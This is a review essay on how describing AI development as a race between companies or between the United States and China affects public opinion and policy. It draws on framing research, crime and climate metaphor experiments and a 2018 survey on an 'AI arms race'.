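# How calling AI development a race shapes policy choices

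## What it means to call AI development a race

An "AI race" is a contest to build or use the most capable artificial intelligence before a rival does. The rivals may be companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or states, nearly always the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American fear of losing such a contest to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Politicians from both American parties and several large AI companies have since adopted the language, and in 2025 the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race".

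The race frame is the description of AI development as a contest with rivals, a finish line and a winner. Critics say it makes safety rules seem like a disadvantage and cooperation seem like giving up. Defenders reply that the contest is real and that governments would be foolish to ignore it.

People described AI development as a race before the current generation of chatbots existed. For *Mainframes*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. They counted any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, including phrases like "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles with such descriptions grew, though their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. Most writers used the frame to explain the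 state of the world, but a growing share either used it to urge a change of policy or criticised it. The Americans who most often used it to urge change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The count stops three years before ChatGPT, so the study shows who used the frame early on but not how common it is today.

### Frames and framing effects

Communication researchers still use a definition of framing that Entman (1993) proposed in *Framing*. Framing something means picking out some aspects of it and making them more noticeable or memorable, in a way that favours a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do. His example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, in which reporters treated distant civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression and commended American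 support for the other side.

Calling AI development a race presents falling behind as the problem, a rival's progress or one's own red tape as the cause, and speed as the remedy. Senator Ted Cruz expressed most of this view in May 2025, when he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations", as Arbel and Tokson report in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026).

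A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts differently changes people's judgements. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the safe programme would "save 200", 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average outcome, but 22 percent chose it when told that 400 would die, which is the same result.

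The two disease descriptions are logically equivalent, but few political arguments offer such equivalent descriptions. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* distinguishes these cases from emphasis frames, which direct attention to different aspects of one issue. Entman cites surveys from the AIDS epidemic: a majority backed the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority backed mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A metaphorical frame also describes one thing in terms of another, as when a writer calls crime a beast, and the reader may carry over relations that the writer never stated. For example, the word "race" implies that AI development has a finish line, even if nobody says so.

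The effect of the race frame is hard to study because the metaphor can also suggest facts about the rivals. Someone who hears that America is "in a race with China" may reasonably infer that China is trying to get there first, or is close behind, and may change their mind because of that inference rather than the metaphor. Belief about who is ahead is a separate influence, which politicians can shape directly with a gap claim, a public claim that a rival leads, or soon will, in a capability that matters. Real rivalry is a third influence. In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a Soviet lead that did not exist, although the two countries were real rivals.

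### What the word implies and what it leaves out

Calling AI development a race compares it to a contest in which competitors share a course and a finish line. Only one can come first, speed alone decides which, and one competitor's gain is another's loss. In an essay quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, described the rule that follows if leaders think of AI this way: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

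People disagree about whether AI development has a finish line. The EA Forum's reference entry *AI race* describes technology races as "winner-take-all" because feedback loops may give the first team to succeed all or most of the benefits. The usual proposed finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people do. If AGI could improve itself, a lead of months might become a lasting one, and the AI might perhaps become superintelligent, far exceeding human ability across most intellectual tasks. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, accept that self-improvement could produce a durable lead, but they argue that the gains would have to compound exponentially, that diminishing returns are the norm in technology, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would let competitors catch up. The disagreement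 depends on how fast AI systems will speed up AI research, which argument alone can't settle.

Officials who see AI development as a race disagree about what would count as winning. According to Transformer, senior people in the Biden administration worried about which country would reach AGI first. David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A country could win one of these contests and lose the other. The lead is also hard to measure. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* lists deployed military systems, research spending, manufacturing and business adoption as possible yardsticks, and remarks that with so many statistics "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

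The metaphor also doesn't account well for accidents that hurt everyone. When a runner trips, the others run on, but an AI failure in one country may do damage in another or be mistaken for an attack. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, worries in *Beyond the AI Race* that a suspicious rival could read a system's malfunction as a deliberate act.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) instead compares AI development to several cities each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates, determined to do it before their enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but that doesn't mean hurrying is in their interest. Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people in the public debate keep confusing the two, and so take the fact that companies are moving fast as proof that they must.

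### Arms races, markets and safety

In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to each other. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) tested AI against political scientist Michael Wallace's stricter definition, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations, driven by their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and arms-race growth above 10 percent. Scharre found no such growth. An outside estimate put American military research on AI at about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent and preferred the term "adoption competition".

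The spending test can miss rapid growth in military AI spending because the amounts are too small to move the total. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget requests for AI, on a narrower count, rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 30 percent a year. Scharre's result shows that AI has not set off a general military build-up, but the two militaries may still be reacting to each other.

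Economic competition is a race in an even looser sense, because several firms can prosper at once and buyers benefit. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that American and Chinese carmakers compete, but no part of American car policy is based on "winning the car race".

Competition can also affect safety, for better or worse. Scharre fears a "race to the bottom", in which militaries field AI systems before testing them properly. He notes that the mere perception of a race could cause this. His example of the effects of haste is the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft whose developers ran 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 American servicemembers. The developers were rushing to meet a funding deadline, not to beat a foreign rival, so the case is evidence about haste in general. In a "race to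 the top", a phrase Anthropic uses for its own strategy, developers would compete to be the safest, and each one's safeguards would push the others to match them. This kind of race has no finish line, and one company's gain need not be another's loss.

Many of these worries rest on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Scharre takes the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis and gives an example from the First World War, when German interest in chemical weapons grew partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. Both armies suffered more and neither gained much. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an essay in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Paraná (2026) sees a similar loop in AI, in which American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then strengthen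 the case in Washington for more restrictions. This can happen even if neither government wants escalation. Scharre notes, however, that a state may sometimes do better by competing even if its rival responds.

### The 2018 warning and the replies to it

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) is the best-known warning about calling AI development a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote it when the rhetoric was just spreading beyond military circles. They granted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambitions. They distinguished three kinds of danger.

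The rhetoric alone could do harm, even if nobody seriously raced. Working out how to use AI well takes slow discussion among many groups, which is harder when people warn of dire consequences if the other side wins. Such warnings might also start an actual race. That race would be dangerous whoever came first, because competitors would have reasons to cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict would rise. If someone won, the victory would concentrate great power in the winner's hands. The two Cambridge researchers suggested that scientists and policymakers instead describe AI in ways that encourage collaboration. They made their case by argument, without an experiment, so the harm from rhetoric alone was still a hypothesis at that point.

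In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a US-China race for dominance largely "a fiction", promoted mainly in the West and often by people who stand to profit from it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the passage. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) leaves aside whether the metaphor is apt and disputes the policy argument based on it. Abiri argues that giving up safety rules to win makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules really slow innovation, and the extra speed improves security on balance, and he denies all three.

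The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) share the theme that the race frame's accuracy matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling, although one contributor, Harding, regards competition between nations over AI as inevitable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a different list of three dangers from the 2018 one: a rival may overtake you, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared what a winner would do with its power, but the third danger leads Rendall and colleagues to doubt that the winner would hold that power.

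American officials have mostly answered by insisting that China is a rival. In September 2026 the Treasury's position was "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, conceded that speed carries risks but judged that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose goals do not quite match their users'.

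Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents conflicting views on whether the greatest risk is the race or the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If it is the ambiguous period, getting through it quickly might be safer. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and colleagues, 2025) describes a middle ground in which governments mix economic, security and status motives and rarely use the openings for cooperation that exist.

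### Four claims

The criticism that calling AI development a race distorts policy combines four separate claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

One claim is that calling AI development a race changes public opinion. Researchers can test for this framing effect by giving two groups the same facts and using the word "race" with only one of them. The claim could be true even if the description is accurate, and even if officials never look at polls. Frequent use of the frame in headlines doesn't prove that it has this effect. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience.

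Another claim is that the race frame influences decision-makers. Officials have briefings and interests that voters lack, so a metaphor might sway them less, but it might equally sway them more because they hear it from lobbyists every week. They could respond to it while the public stayed indifferent, because few voters follow subjects like export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips to China. The effect is hard to establish because a policy decision may come before the rhetoric. A minister who has already decided to deregulate may cite the race as a justification, and the record will then show the word next to the policy even though it didn't influence the decision.

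Whether the race frame is accurate depends on what China and the United States are doing and, as Grace insists, on whether going fast actually serves them. How the frame affects people is a separate question. Even an accurate description may do damage if hearing it makes two real rivals more suspicious than they need to be, and an inaccurate one may influence nobody.

The last claim is that the frame keeps decision-makers from seriously considering safety measures and cooperation. Entman described how this can happen. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders and the press debated whether to go to war soon or try sanctions first, with war probably to follow. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the debate, so journalists did not treat it as news, it won few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to take it up. This did not require anyone to change their preference between war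 and sanctions. Xiao sees the same risk in AI, where proposing cooperation can look like conceding an advantage. Arbel and Tokson go further, writing that safety standards, slower development and military agreements become inconceivable once the only question is who finishes first. They infer this from the metaphor and do not document a case in which an option disappeared. Establishing the claim would require showing that governments would otherwise have considered the missing option. Showing that the public and its leaders believe in a race that does not exist would not be enough, because they could believe in it and still keep talks with the rival on the agenda.

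## Experiments on metaphors for crime and climate change

Psychologists were testing whether metaphors change people's policy preferences well before the AI race became a political theme. Their best-known experiments are about crime, and a later one compares a "war" on climate change with a "race" against it. In these experiments, the researchers changed the metaphor but kept the facts the same, so they tested for a framing effect in the strict sense.

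### The city of Addison

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students at two Californian universities a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other half that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both groups saw the same figures, with reported crimes rising from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007, and murders from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

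Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, more prisons, harsher penalties) and reform (finding root causes, better schools, a stronger economy). Enforcement made up 74 percent of the proposals from students who had read about a beast and 56 percent of the proposals from those who had read about a virus. The two psychologists had predicted this pattern from a small survey about literal beasts and viruses. People who imagined a wild animal loose in a city wanted to hunt it down and cage or kill it, while people who imagined an epidemic wanted to find the source and stop the spread.

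A shorter version of the metaphor had almost as large an effect. In an online experiment with 253 usable responses, participants read texts that were identical except that one called crime a "beast" ravaging the city and the other called it a "virus". Enforcement made up 71 percent of proposals in the beast group and 54 percent in the virus group. Many people had asked for more police, which could mean catching criminals or keeping teenagers out of trouble, so the researchers also asked what a police officer's role in Addison was. After they used those answers to reclassify the ambiguous proposals, the shares fell to 59 and 37 percent.

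Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to mark the most influential part of the report, most chose the crime statistics, which were identical in both versions. Only 3 percent of the students, and 7 percent of participants in the one-word experiment, picked the metaphor. Leaving those people out did not change the results.

Further experiments examined how the metaphor might work. In one, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report with no metaphor in it. Merely having the word in mind had no effect on their answers (64 against 65 percent for enforcement). In another, the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first, and it again had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor gives readers a structure into which they fit what follows, so they understand a phrase like "defense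 systems" differently in a story about beasts than in one about infection. If they are right, the word "race" should matter more in the title of a government plan than in its closing paragraph.

In the remaining experiment, 178 participants chose what to investigate from a list of four options: schools, the economy, the police and the prisons. The list might have reminded beast readers of reforms they had overlooked, and it did seem to make reform more popular in both groups. But 40 percent of beast readers still chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent of virus readers. A metaphor may therefore change how people rank their options even when they can see all of them.

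In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), participants read about crime described as either a beast or a virus, then chose from a list of policies: street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform, and welfare and jobs. Two of the three experiments added a fifth policy, neighbourhood watch programmes with more community outreach. Among 939 people, 42 percent of those who read the beast metaphor ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 31 percent of those who read the virus metaphor.

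Again, only 3 percent of those asked named the metaphor as an influence. People may prefer to cite statistics because it makes them look rational, so two of the experiments tested memory instead. Participants were asked to fill in the missing word in the report's opening sentence, and fewer than half could. Of those who remembered the metaphor, 54 percent had chosen a policy that matched it, compared with 56 percent of those who had forgotten. Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this as evidence that metaphors influence people without their noticing.

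The list of policies affected the answers more than the metaphor did. Adding neighbourhood watch to the list raised the share of enforcement choices by about 31 points, nearly three times the difference between the beast and virus metaphors. Part of that rise came from the researchers' decision to count neighbourhood watch as enforcement, although the people who had rated the policies beforehand placed it near the middle between reform and enforcement. This option later became central to a dispute.

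### A failed replication and a disputed answer

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) objected that the earlier studies had not included a text with neither the beast nor the virus metaphor. Without one, it was hard to tell whether the beast had pushed people towards enforcement, the virus had pushed them away from it, or both. The earlier researchers had also not asked participants what they preferred before reading the text. The Addison text also used other figurative language, saying for example that the city had been "in good shape" and had "succumbed to" crime, which might have reinforced either metaphor.

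The three Dutch researchers therefore added a control group that read "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions of all three texts without the supporting phrases. They ran the experiment once in the Netherlands, with 253 people, and three times in the United States, with 259, 252 and 1,026 people. In the Dutch experiment and the first American one, participants ranked the five policies before and after reading.

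The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 2, according to how many of their two favourite policies were enforcement policies. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 for people who read about a beast, 1.09 for those who read about a virus and 1.10 for those who read about a problem. Neither removing the supporting phrases nor looking only at first choices made a difference. The three smaller experiments could easily have missed a small effect, so the researchers ran the fourth. They calculated that detecting such an effect reliably takes at least 967 people.

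Preferences shifted in the experiments that measured them twice. In the American one, the average score rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, whichever version people read. Steen and colleagues inferred that reading about crime makes people want more enforcement. That is plausible, but nobody ranked the policies twice without reading the text. The first ranking also concerned the country's top ten cities, while the second concerned Addison, where crime was out of control, so some of the rise may come from the change in the question.

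Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the public had come to see neighbourhood watch as closer to reform than to enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), its average rating fell from 58.7 among 35 people in 2011 to 36.7 among 242 people in 2014, while ratings of the other four policies barely changed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention news about race and policing during those years as a possible reason. Steen and colleagues had followed the earlier practice of counting neighbourhood watch as enforcement.

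Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform instead. They combined data from the 350 people in the largest Dutch-led experiment who had read the original beast or virus text with data from 526 people in a new experiment of their own. In the combined data, 34.0 percent of beast readers and 29.6 percent of virus readers preferred an enforcement policy. They concluded that an outdated coding scheme had hidden the original effect.

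There were good reasons to recode the option. The old rating came from only 35 people and was barely above the midpoint, and community outreach does not sound much like enforcement. But the evidence for the recovered effect is weak. A direct comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.16, which means that if the metaphor had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in six. The usual threshold is less than one in twenty.

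The reply reports a significant effect (p = 0.041) because it uses a more complex statistical model, which a computer procedure selected from a set of candidates. The model allows the metaphor to affect men and women differently. As such models are usually read, the significant effect applies only to women, and the estimated effect for men is almost exactly zero. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had not predicted a difference between the sexes.

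The direction of the result also depends on how the neighbourhood watch option is counted. When it is counted as enforcement, 54 percent of people who read that crime was a beast and 61 percent of those who read that it was a virus favoured enforcement, the reverse of the original finding. When people who chose the option are excluded, the share is 43 percent in both groups. Thibodeau and Boroditsky made the same exclusion in their 2013 data and still found the effect.

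The metaphor does seem to have affected which policies readers chose. When the five policies are compared separately, rather than grouped into reform and enforcement, the choices of beast and virus readers differed (p = 0.003). The clearest gap was in neighbourhood watch, which 20 percent of beast readers and 32 percent of virus readers chose. But beast readers were somewhat more likely to choose welfare and jobs (24 percent against 18), which is a reform policy under any reasonable coding. This doesn't look like a general shift from reform to enforcement.

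The reply also includes an experiment that avoids the problem by offering only two policies, street patrols and education reform. Among the 521 participants, 61.0 percent of those who read that crime was a beast preferred patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who read that it was a virus. Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor, and got a p-value of 0.039. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08. This experiment is the best evidence in the reply because its answers need no recoding, and it suggests an effect less than half as large as the one in 2011.

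Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected to the control text. When they asked 248 people to rate the wordings, "problem" made crime sound much less severe than "beast" or "virus" did, so the control differed from the metaphors in severity as well as in being literal. They added that random assignment makes it unnecessary to measure preferences beforehand. Both objections are fair, but neither explains why Steen and colleagues found no difference between the beast and virus groups. For the race frame, the comparison with plain language matters most, because politicians who don't call AI development a race usually don't use a metaphor for it at all.

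The two psychologists' own estimates of the metaphor's effect had shrunk by then. In 2011 they reported that the metaphor moved opinion by 18 to 22 points in two of their experiments, more than the 8 or 9 points that separated Republicans from other participants. In 2015 they put the metaphor's effect at 5 to 7 points and the party difference at 10 to 20 points.

### Later tests and the size of the effect

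In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) returned to the original design, in which participants write their own proposals. They translated the Addison text into German and gave it to 115 students and graduates. Among participants whose answers clearly favoured one approach, 19 of the 44 who read the beast version proposed enforcement, compared with 10 of the 41 who read the virus version.

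Christmann and Göhring called this a successful replication, but the evidence is weak. The result is significant only in a one-tailed test, which does not test for an effect in the opposite direction. They also left out 30 people who had proposed reform and enforcement in equal measure. The original study had split such answers between the two categories, and when Christmann and Göhring did the same, the difference was no longer significant. German speakers also rarely call a social problem a beast, so the beast metaphor may have sounded odd to participants.

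Here is how the beast and virus groups compared in the main experiments, by the percentage who favoured enforcement:

| Experiment | People counted | Beast | Virus | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, own proposals | 455 | 74 | 56 | 18 |
| The same, one-word metaphor | 246 | 71 | 54 | 17 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013, listed policies | 939 | 42 | 31 | 11 |
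| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment, original text and coding | 350 | 52 | 58 | −6 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies | 521 | 61 | 53 | 8 |
| Christmann and Göhring, 2016, mixed answers left out | 85 | 43 | 24 | 19 |

The large gaps come from experiments in which people thought up their own solutions. When people choose from a list, the gap is smaller and less reliable. This difference may be real, since a metaphor could influence which ideas occur to someone more than which idea they prefer after seeing the alternatives. The early results may also have been partly luck, and no experiment in the table compares the two formats directly.

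Prior knowledge may also limit a metaphor's effect. Christmann and Göhring mention another study of theirs, on the refugee crisis and radical Islamism in Germany, in which metaphors influenced only people who knew little about the subject. Nearly everyone is familiar with crime, and more people have settled views on it than on export controls or the testing of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Crime experiments might therefore understate the effect of a metaphor for AI.

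During the pandemic, *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi, 2021) tested a metaphor that was already widespread. In the study, 202 Italians read six short texts about problems such as contact-tracing apps, vaccine distribution and false news. One group read versions full of military language, and the other read neutral versions. After each text, participants chose three statements from a set of six. Half of the six fitted a wartime outlook, such as suspending personal liberties or leaving decisions to the government.

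The war metaphor made no significant difference overall. People who read the military versions made an average of 3.37 warlike choices out of a possible 18, and those who read the neutral versions made 3.04 (p = 0.25). In the military group only, people chose more warlike statements if they were further to the right politically or got more of their news from social media and independent channels. Panzeri and colleagues described this analysis as exploratory, and they tried many possible predictors on a small sample, so the link with political views needs a separate test. The link also conflicts with the American crime experiments, in which the metaphor influenced other participants but barely affected Republicans.

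The timing may explain the lack of an overall effect. The survey ran in June 2020, after Italian politicians and newspapers had spent three months calling the pandemic a war, so people in the neutral group had already heard the metaphor many times. The experiment could measure only the effect of one more exposure.

A 2019 meta-analysis pooled 91 experiments on political metaphors, with nearly 35,000 participants. It included only studies that compared a metaphor with non-metaphorical wording, so it excluded the original beast and virus experiments but included the four by Steen and colleagues. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary, and by convention an effect of around 0.2 or below is small.

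The average combines two kinds of experiment. In 55 of them, researchers changed metaphorical words, for instance by writing that a currency was "under fire", and the effect was 0.04. If half the public already supported a policy, an effect of that size would move support by one to two percentage points. In the other 36, the whole message followed a metaphorical idea, whether or not it used metaphorical words. For example, an election story about who is winning and losing treats the election as a race even if the word "race" never appears. The effect in these experiments was 0.22, which would move support by roughly nine points in an evenly divided public.

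Political talk about an AI race resembles the second kind more than the first. Speeches on the subject usually also say who is ahead, what losing would mean and how little time is left. But messages of this kind often differ in information as well as framing, so the larger figure measures more than a framing effect, and only the smaller one comes close to isolating the effect of word choice.

The same meta-analysis found larger effects on beliefs about an issue (0.29) than on attitudes such as support for a policy (0.10), and no clear effect on what people intended to do. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which often happens when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, so the true averages may be lower.

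### A war on climate change or a race against it

Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) tested the race metaphor itself in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*. They wrote three versions of a short, fictional news article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions, which described the efforts as a war on climate change, a race against it, or simply the issue of climate change. About 3,000 Americans took part online, according to an account in The Conversation. The wording differed throughout the article. For example, the country would "combat" excessive energy use in the war version and "go after" it in the race version.

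People who read about a "war" against climate change saw the problem as more urgent and dangerous than people who read about a "race" against it, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. They also agreed more with the evidence that global warming is real and caused by humans. The result did not depend on whether the article's emission goals were for the near or distant future. Readers of the neutral version mostly fell between the other two groups.

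So the word "race" did not make people feel more urgency than plain language did, and it may have made them feel less. This counts against the idea that calling something a race is alarming in itself. The evidence that "race" lowers urgency compared with no metaphor is weaker than the evidence for a difference between war and race, which is the firmest contrast. Flusberg and colleagues report only that readers who saw no metaphor "tended to" respond in between the war and race groups.

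According to The Conversation, the researchers' explanation is that war makes people think of death, destruction and the consequences of defeat, and so makes them want to avoid losing. The war article also used frightening language, including a "deadly battle" and a war "we can't afford to lose", so some of the difference may come from the intensity of the writing. A race can be made frightening too, and speeches about AI often present losing to China as a disaster. The climate article described a milder race, so it can't show how people would react to those speeches.

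Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, adapted the war and neutral texts but dropped the race version. They recruited 63 liberal Democrats and 63 conservative Republicans, and measured their emotions and attitudes before and after reading. The war text made both groups more afraid, Republicans especially, but not angrier. It changed attitudes to climate action mainly among Democrats. The attitudes of aggressive people changed no more than those of others, although the researchers had expected this group to respond most to talk of war.

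The group that the text frightened most was therefore not the group it persuaded most. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the meta-analysis suggests that most effects of this kind are small. The lack of a clear change among 63 Republicans is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. However, Gaele and colleagues cite an unpublished study with a similar pattern, in which a large, politically mixed sample read articles built on other climate metaphors, such as Mother Earth or corporations as drug addicts. Liberals and conservatives both liked the articles, but only the liberals became more supportive of climate action.

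Metaphors have had clearer effects when they explain how something works. The Conversation describes research in which people read that climate change is like a disease, in that human behaviour makes both worse, both tend to progress, and treating the cause works better than treating the symptoms. These readers accepted the scientific account of global warming more often than people who read a different analogy or none. This fits the meta-analysis, in which metaphors affected people's beliefs more than their policy preferences.

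### From a hazard to a rival country

The race metaphor can suggest opposite attitudes to foreign success, depending on the opponent. In a race against climate change, all countries are on the same side against a hazard, so Americans also benefit if China cuts its emissions faster than expected. In the AI race the opponent is another country, and the metaphor makes Chinese progress look like an American loss. Sharing clean technology makes sense in the climate race, but someone who sees AI as a race with China will probably regard sharing a technical advance as helping the other side.

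Chinese officials can also read American speeches and respond to them, whereas a hazard such as climate change does not react to the metaphors people use for it. An experiment in which people read a text alone and answer questions leaves out the rival's response, which is central to the worry about a security dilemma. The Wall Street Game, a laboratory game in which two players decide whether to cooperate, comes closer because each player's result depends on what the other does.

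"Urgency" also means different things in the two cases. People who feel more urgency about climate change will usually want to cut emissions sooner, but those who feel more urgency about AI might want to build it faster, or might equally want safety rules or an agreement with China before it is too late. The climate experiments measured concern about a danger and willingness to act against it. They did not need to test whether people would accept one danger, such as less testing, to avoid another, such as falling behind. A 2018 survey experiment directly tested the phrase "AI arms race" on Americans.

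The crime and climate experiments are most useful for estimating how large an effect to expect in AI. Mentioning a race once, with the facts held constant, will probably change average support for a policy by a few percentage points at most. Reliably detecting a five-point gap between two groups takes about 3,000 participants, so an experiment with 1,000 could easily miss a real effect of that size.

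The effects of repeated use are harder to study. The 2011 crime experiments suggest how small effects could add up, since people who had read a metaphor looked for information that fitted it. Familiarity could also weaken a metaphor, until "race" means little more than "competition". Researchers who test the race frame on Americans today face the same difficulty as the Italian team in 2020, because many of the people who read the neutral text have already heard that AI is a race with China and may have that in mind when they answer.

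## Surveys of Americans about an AI race with China

Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI and China, but hardly anyone has tested whether calling the rivalry a race changes the answers. The closest study is a 2018 survey experiment about an "AI arms race". Later polls have mostly asked whether the United States should lead in AI and whether it should accept slower progress in return for safety rules, and most Americans have said yes to both.

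### The 2018 arms race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov ran in June 2018. In one experiment in the survey, everyone first read that "leading analysts believe" an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. The control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three additional texts.

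The pro-nationalist text reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. It made a gap claim by quoting a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project and said China was on a path to "getting there first". The text about the risks of an arms race warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, causing catastrophic accidents. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The "common humanity" text repeated the warning about accidents word for word but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared a disaster but thought that researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

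Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The percentages who agreed were:

| Group | People | Invest more | Cooperate |
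|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49 | 49 |
| Pro-nationalist | 505 | 48 | 46 |
| Risks of an arms race | 493 | 46 | 50 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50 | 51 |

Zhang and Dafoe found that most of the messages had little effect on responses. Even the gap claim in the pro-nationalist text did not raise support for military investment. The one exception was the risks text, which reduced agreement with the investment statement by a reported 27 percent.

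With the text, support for investment fell by only three points, while opposition rose from 14 to 20 percent. The 27 percent figure appears to describe the drop in the average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). If people who answered "don't know" count as average, the score fell from about 0.61 to 0.45, a drop of 27 percent. But a percentage change means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. If the same answers had been scored from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of less than 5 percent. The change is roughly 0.15 standard deviations, similar to the average effect of political metaphors. In their own summary, Zhang and Dafoe describe it as a slight decrease.

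Even this small effect may not be real. The common humanity text contained the same warning about accidents, yet support for investment in that group was no lower than in the control group. Musk's words may have frightened people more than Hawking's, but chance is another explanation. The experiment compared three texts with the control group on two statements, which makes six comparisons. With that many, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one will look significant even if none of the texts has any effect.

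Support for more military investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation, with a correlation of −0.05, so many respondents evidently did not see the policies as alternatives. Among people who had read the risks text, the correlation was −0.12, so a few more of them may have seen a conflict. Some people agree with almost any statement, which raises such correlations and could hide a somewhat more negative relationship. Zhang and Dafoe also report that only 29 percent of those who favoured cooperation favoured more investment. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero, since about half of all respondents favoured investment.

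Every group in the experiment, including the control group, read that an arms race was beginning, and both policy statements repeated the phrase. Zhang and Dafoe therefore measured the effect of adding a further argument to the race frame, not the effect of the frame itself. Support for military investment might also have been 49 percent among people who had read nothing about a race, or it might have been lower. About half of the control group still wanted to cooperate with China after reading about an arms race with it.

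### Later experiments

No published experiment seems to have filled this gap, although a few have tested related messages. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies for adopting AI. A short text can therefore change views on AI policy. But the positive and negative messages differed in content as well as framing, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a single word.

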